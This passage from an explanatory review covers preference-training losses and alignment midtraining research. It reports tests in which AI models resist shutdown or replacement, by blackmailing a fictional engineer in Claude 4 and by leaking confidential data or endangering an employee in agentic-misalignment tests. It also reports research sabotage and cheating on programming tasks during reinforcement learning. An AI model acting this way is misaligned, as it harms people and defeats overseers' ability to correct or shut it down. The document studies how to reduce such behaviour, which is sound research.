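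L_DPO + ηβ × E_base[ −log π(y|x) ]

The second part is an SFT loss on the baseline responses. If the baseline is the set of preferred responses, this is the likelihood term developers were already using, except for the averaging over tokens. Liu and colleagues add that changing β in plain DPO only rescales the gradient from each pair, while the SFT loss changes its direction.

The result is a guarantee. The policy's shortfall in true reward, compared with any policy that the data cover well, shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. This relies on several assumptions:

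- People's choices follow the usual preference formula, and the true reward is bounded and lies among the reward functions under consideration.
- The comparisons cover both the baseline responses and the policy used as a standard, though they need not cover every bad response.
- The set of reward functions is regular enough for the order of the two choices not to matter. Linear models with bounded parameters satisfy this, but a neural network of fixed size generally does not.
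- Training finds the exact minimum.

The guarantee also contains a factor of (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 22,000 when R is 5, so the theorem explains why the term should help but does not predict how well a real model will do. The theorem also does not explain OpenAI's pretraining mix, because the argument concerns responses to prompts that the comparisons cover, and an encyclopedia article is not such a response.

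Liu and colleagues found modest benefits when they trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with η at 0.005. GPT-4 preferred these models' responses to those of plain DPO 56% and 54% of the time, but with only 150 prompts per comparison, the margin of error is larger than either lead. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

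### ORPO, a single-stage version

DPO normally begins after supervised finetuning. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) combine the two stages and drop the reference model. They had finetuned a 350-million-parameter model on preferred responses alone and found, as Pang and colleagues did, that the rejected responses became more likely too. Their loss is therefore the ordinary SFT loss plus a small penalty:

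L_ORPO = L_SFT − λ × log σ( log( odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ) )

The odds of a response are P/(1 − P), where P is its average probability per token (a geometric mean). If P is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the other, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the preference part of the loss is 0.51. With λ at 0.1, this part adds only 0.05 to an SFT loss of 0.69, so the model is trained mainly by imitation, with preference as a correction.

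A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way won 11.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. Zephyr-7B-β, which was trained from the same base model with SFT and then DPO, won 11.0%. The standard errors are about one point, so this shows that one training stage can match two, but not that it is better.

### When the term hurts

The likelihood term remained in use in 2025 and 2026. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model for judging other models' answers, trained with α set to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to switch the term on in TRL, a public training library, by listing two losses and their weights. In *Reg-DPO* (2025), which applies the idea to video generation, plain DPO made the model steadily worse, and adding an SFT term reversed the decline.

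The practice is far from universal, however. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, treats preference training as a way to go beyond what SFT can teach. Its developers took responses that were no longer useful as examples and paired them with even worse ones, reasoning that the gap between two responses matters more than the quality of either. A likelihood term fits such data poorly because it would train the model to imitate responses from which it has little left to learn. The loss that *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer* gives for the OLMo setting has no such term and instead divides each log ratio by the length of the response.

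Im and colleagues made the most direct comparison, training three models on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons between responses from various other models. Their own alternative, N-DPO, also divides by length, and it penalises changes in the combined probability of the two responses. If two responses start at 0.4 and 0.3, it allows them to move to 0.2 and 0.5 but discourages a fall in both. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and average scores on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

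| Model and measure | Before | DPO | DPO with SFT term | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | 18.2 | 23.7 | 20.1 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 18.8 | 21.7 | 4.1 | 25.0 |
| OLMo 7B, AlpacaEval | 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Mistral 7B, seven tests | 64.9 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, seven tests | 68.2 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| OLMo 7B, seven tests | 61.5 | 59.9 | 56.6 | 62.2 |

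The SFT term helped Mistral and Llama on the seven tests, but it lowered every model's win rate compared with plain DPO. The collapse in the Llama model's win rate suggests that the SFT term outweighed the preference training. On held-out pairs, the reward implied by the model's probabilities favoured the preferred response only 38% of the time, compared with 75% after plain DPO and the 50% expected from guessing. This Llama model had already been fully trained as an assistant, and the UltraFeedback responses may have been worse than its own.

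Too large a weight could have the same effect. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried SFT weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got its best AlpacaEval 2.0 result at 0.03. At 0.5, the SFT and DPO terms were about equal at the start of training. A developer who copied the weight of 1 that worked for mathematics could easily conclude that the SFT term is harmful.

Plain DPO is also sensitive to its settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used Olmo 3's public data to train Qwen models with many combinations of β and learning rate. Without a likelihood term, the best combination at 4 billion parameters beat the SFT model in an estimated 73% of comparisons. The worst combinations left the model worse than it was before DPO. Loss on held-out pairs poorly predicted which settings were good, and the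 best settings for conversation differed from the best for fixed tests of ability. A fair test of the likelihood term would therefore require tuning DPO separately with and without it.

The SFT term does not replace the pretraining mix, even when it works as intended. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied length-normalised DPO with an SFT term. The term largely stopped preferred responses from becoming less likely, but the model still lost ability on tasks outside the training target, as the difference between the term's data and the pretraining mix would suggest. A developer could still add a gradient on broader text to DPO's gradient, as OpenAI did with PPO.

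## Can pretraining-style text itself teach aligned behaviour?

In OpenAI's original recipe, pretraining text only preserved abilities, while demonstrations and rankings taught the model how an assistant should behave. The pretraining text may even have undermined that teaching, since mixing it in made InstructGPT less truthful on TruthfulQA. Researchers have since labelled or written text so that ordinary next-token training makes a model behave better. This works well when the tests resemble the text and later training is consistent with it. It is much less clear whether the benefit survives long reinforcement learning aimed at other goals.

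### Labelling good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues questioned the practice of teaching a model to imitate bad text and then training it to stop in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They used automatic scorers instead of human judges to check for offensive language, personal information, or code that broke Python's style guide.

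Conditional training, the best of the five methods, puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line of code, depending on its score. The model learns to predict both kinds of text. To generate text, the researchers prompt the model with the "good" marker. Suppose 2% of the training sentences are insults and the scorer marks them all as bad. An ordinary model would write insults about 2% of the time. A conditional model learns that insults never follow the "good" marker, but it can still learn facts and vocabulary from the insulting sentences. Filtering out bad text loses that information, and on two of the three tasks filtering reduced general ability more than any other method.

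Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The models did about as well as ordinary ones on language tests, but worse on programming. It also helped to use feedback from the start. A model pretrained normally on half the text, with feedback only for the rest, scored 0.0018 for leaking personal information, compared with 0.0013 for conditional training throughout.

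Korbak and colleagues left out their reinforcement learning runs because the results were not competitive with supervised finetuning, so the comparison does not show that conditional training beats RLHF. The scorers also measured properties visible in a single sentence, and such labels are harder to define for behaviour such as staying honest when a lie would help finish a task.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

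The web contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens of selected text. In some runs, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations.

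To produce these documents, the researchers had a language model write 2,671 questions based on articles and other material about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal either to the developers' goals or to the current AI's goals. Other models then wrote thousands of documents per question, including news stories, research papers and film plots. In one set, the AI chooses the aligned action and the text explains why it rejected the alternative, while in the other it chooses the misaligned action.

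The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives results after identical SFT and DPO, with a prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Synthetic documents | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| None, and most web text about AI removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
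| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Aligned, in a final extra stage | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned, in a final extra stage | 73.5% | 42.6% |

Aligned documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% in the base model, and the difference remained large after post-training, at 34% without them and 9% with them. Adding good examples also worked better than removing text about AI. After post-training, a final extra stage of only a billion tokens, half of them synthetic, was as effective as using aligned documents throughout. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model.

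The alignment tax averaged 2 to 4 percentage points across seven ability tests, but some individual losses were larger. With aligned documents throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physics. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much of these losses was due to chance.

After post-training, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline model, which had no synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, making the behaviour easier for later training to suppress. The two models that saw misaligned documents only late ended up worse than the baseline, so timing may matter. But the first model became less misaligned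 early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on misaligned documents, and the researchers had no explanation for that. These results don't support a simple rule that models imitate whatever AI behaviour is described in their training data.

### What the multiple-choice test measures

The researchers presented each question with the options in both orders, so a model that ignored the content would choose the misaligned action half the time, even if it always picked the first option. The baseline's 45% is close to that, and this model also had the strongest tendency to choose by position. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from teaching the model to recognise which answer an AI assistant is supposed to give. That is useful, but it differs from removing an established preference for misbehaving.

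The aligned documents also covered the same situations as the questions. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers wrote another 1,503 questions from a textbook and generated no documents for them. Misaligned choices on these fell from 40% to 6% in the base models, so the models had not merely memorised answers. However, the new questions were still of the same kind, with the same format and similar risks. Text that matched the questions less closely worked much less well. One set of documents added kind, dependable AI companions to public-domain fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, and produced little of the benefit.

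Other training can also produce low scores on this test. With the same prompt, two public models of about the same size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that text about AI changes a model's answers, but weaker evidence that developers need such text to get good answers.

### Explaining a specification before finetuning

Several AI companies publish a specification or constitution, a document that describes how their models should behave and often why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing such a specification before finetuning them on demonstrations. They did this because a set of good demonstrations can fit several motives.

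Researchers wrote two specifications that included the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One specification explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then finetuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

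Bayes' rule gives a simplified picture of how this could work. For two possible motives A and B,

P(A | examples) / P(B | examples) = [P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If both motives predict the cheese preferences equally well, the ratio in the first brackets is 1. The examples then leave the balance between A and B unchanged, so it depends on the documents. A neural network doesn't literally calculate this, but the rule implies that the documents should matter most when the examples are ambiguous.

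Li and colleagues then tested a more realistic problem, agentic misalignment. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can protect itself by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained why fear of termination can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The finetuning examples were short conversations, very different from the tests.

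| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Finetuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then finetuning | 5% | 7% |

The figures are rates of harmful action. Documents alone or finetuning alone had much less effect than the two together. In these tests, the researchers started from models that had already learned to follow instructions. One of them notes in the discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong that this is not the order they normally intend.

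The advantage of the documents shrank as finetuning data increased. The researchers varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. The documents helped a great deal when there were few examples, and with them Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many reasoning examples to reach a given result. With 80,000 examples, finetuning Qwen3 on written reasoning alone caught up, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. The test was then too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

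Li and colleagues used the same method to compare ways of writing a specification. Starting from five rules, they wrote one version that explained the values behind each rule and another of equal length that added more detailed rules. Both produced better behaviour than the five rules alone. Explanations were better than extra rules at stopping models from reinterpreting their own safety policy to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of responses with the five rules alone, 12% with the added rules and 2% with the explanations.

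### Anthropic's documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Anthropic used related methods to correct a fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the fault to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tool use. They think the model treated the blackmail prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story might. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

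The researchers tested several remedies, mostly on experimental versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. The table gives the rate of misbehaviour either on the blackmail test alone or averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |
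| SFT on refusals of similar temptations | Three tests | 22% | 15% |
| The same, with explicit ethical reasoning | Three tests | 22% | 3% |
| SFT on advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | Three tests | 22% | about 1% |

The documents included fictional stories about AI characters who behave well, many of them about difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Two differences might explain why these stories helped when the *Huckleberry Finn* documents failed. Anthropic's stories described how a character reached a decision and handled its feelings, while much of the other fiction was plot and scenery. Anthropic's models were also far more capable. Neither group isolated which difference mattered.

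The second row is surprising because all 10,000 examples showed a model declining a temptation much like those in the tests. The researchers got the better result in the third row by prompting a model to think carefully about ethics while writing the examples, then removing that prompt before training. The examples in the fourth row were less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. They contained just 3 million tokens, yet they worked as well as 85 million tokens of the examples with ethical reasoning. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution better, the rate was 19%.

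Training a model directly on scenarios like those in the test can also hide a wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing reinforcement learning prompts that asked for something harmful. Although the tools were useless for the requests, misbehaviour on the three tests fell faster during training than with the original prompts. They call this improvement small but significant. They also ran reinforcement learning on models trained with and without the constitutional documents, and the models trained with them did better throughout.

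These experiments used different models and starting rates, so the reductions can't be added up or ranked. Anthropic's released models also changed in other ways at the same time. But the evidence supports using documents and demonstrations together, since documents alone left a blackmail rate of 19%.

### A test on Gemini 3 Flash

Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a short document of desirable traits, then generated two kinds of training data from it. The midtraining documents, such as forum threads, emails and research papers, described a Gemini that had the traits. The SFT conversations showed an assistant acting on those traits.

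They tested the models in situations unlike the training conversations. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions. In another, an automated auditor had five turns to make the model violate a trait. SFT helped on all four safety tests, and midtraining helped on most, often adding to the benefit of SFT. The models' abilities stayed about the same.

The team spent many weeks on midtraining without a positive result, and early attempts often badly damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant seemed to help, as did removing repeated patterns from the documents, such as a character who criticises Gemini and then realises that it was right. Repeated patterns also caused problems in SFT data. Examples meant to teach the model when to ask for clarification led it to ask even about "What is 1+1?", because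 nearly every example contained a clarifying question.

The early midtrained models could also list the desired traits without showing them in conversation. Anthropic found that models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed less, but Google DeepMind's experience shows that recall can improve before behaviour does. A developer who tests only what a model knows about its specification could easily overestimate how well the training worked.

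### Do models revert to their pretraining?

One argument for putting values into pretraining is that later changes are shallow. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity" and explains it in terms of compression. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, because a token with probability p needs only −log₂ p bits. According to the paper, further training changes a model's compression of each earlier dataset in inverse relation to that dataset's size. If this relation were exact and the pretraining data were a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data would change a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. In the paper's experiments, the effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

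The theory of elasticity assumes a particular data distribution, and the researchers did not test the effect throughout pretraining and alignment. Old behaviour can also return without elasticity. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail is that safety training had never changed how the model behaved when using tools, so there was no change to undo. Elasticity also doesn't predict that a small batch of synthetic documents will have a lasting effect, because the batch is a tiny share of pretraining. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), documents about compassion for animals raised a model's score on that subject to 77%, compared with 40% for instruction tuning, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instructions.

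If early training is hard to undo, values should last longer when they are present from the start. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of pretraining documents. They used the voice of the future assistant to judge the preceding text by a constitution. On moral dilemmas that the training did not target, a 3-billion-parameter model made misaligned choices 19 percentage points less often when the reflections appeared throughout pretraining than when they appeared only at the end. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a fifth as much text, the difference was only about 4 points.

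Tice and colleagues found that adding documents late worked about as well as using them throughout. This may differ from the result for reflections because Tice's documents closely matched the test questions, which a model can learn quickly, while the reflections had to influence decisions in unfamiliar situations. Minder and colleagues also found that late reflections were enough for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared starting points for measures such as rephrasing harmful text. Starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining often made models most robust under ordinary text generation, while starting at the beginning worked best when the generation method steered towards safe text.

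Values added from the start also weakened with further training. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on chemistry material, all the models followed the constitution less well, though those with early reflections still followed it better than the others. Resistance to direct harmful requests collapsed in every model, but replaying a little of the earlier safety data restored it. The advantage on moral dilemmas also depended on post-training with responses in the same style as the reflections.

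### When later examples disagree

Real finetuning data contains mistakes and reflects mixed motives. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of such data on models of up to 110 billion parameters. The models assigned trading jobs to ships' crews in an invented world. Some were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All were then finetuned on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

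When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents. This result agrees with the cheese experiment. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, even though it had been trained on 190 million tokens of midtraining text. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

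Bayes' rule makes this less surprising. Suppose the documents make the charter 1,000 times as likely as profit to be the right motive, and each conflicting example is twice as likely under profit. Ten such examples would cancel the effect of the documents, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the model saw 164. On this view, documents can teach the model which motive is right when the examples fit both, but they can't outweigh examples that clearly favour the other motive.

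The documents also helped only partly with rules that finetuning never demonstrated. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. The benefit was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone applying them. This is a serious limit, because developers want such text to cover situations they have no examples for. The evidence comes mostly from single training runs in one artificial setting, though a second experiment with an invented programming language also found poor transfer to undemonstrated rules. Baines and colleagues note that *Constitutional midtraining*, another 2026 study, found benefits in several settings, but smaller benefits when a model had to resist active pressure.

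### Does the effect survive long reinforcement learning?

Tice and colleagues used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large part of training for leading models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model similar to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same number of tokens of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

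On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the aligned and misaligned documents mostly had similar effects, and both copies trained on them did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as programming problems that it could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

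The benefit of Anthropic's documents, by contrast, lasted through reinforcement learning. Either of two differences could explain this. Anthropic's runs used tasks that targeted harmlessness, so the reward encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, while OpenAI rewarded only correct answers. Anthropic's documents also described the character of the model being trained, while OpenAI's described fictional AI systems in general. Neither company has tested the other's combination of reward and documents.

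Baines and colleagues compared training methods more directly on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. When they finetuned it on the ambiguous examples, the charter documents made it follow the charter 34 percentage points more often. With reinforcement learning on the same task and no written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points. In a version that reasoned before answering, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

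Geodesic Research, the group that led *Alignment Pretraining*, now says the method does not work in every case once models go through the post-training that companies use. It thinks long reinforcement learning for capabilities may be the most important source of misalignment, and is looking for starting models whose values persist through it. Testing this would require putting models with and without the documents through a long run that rewards success on difficult tasks, including some where cheating earns reward. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in such a run.
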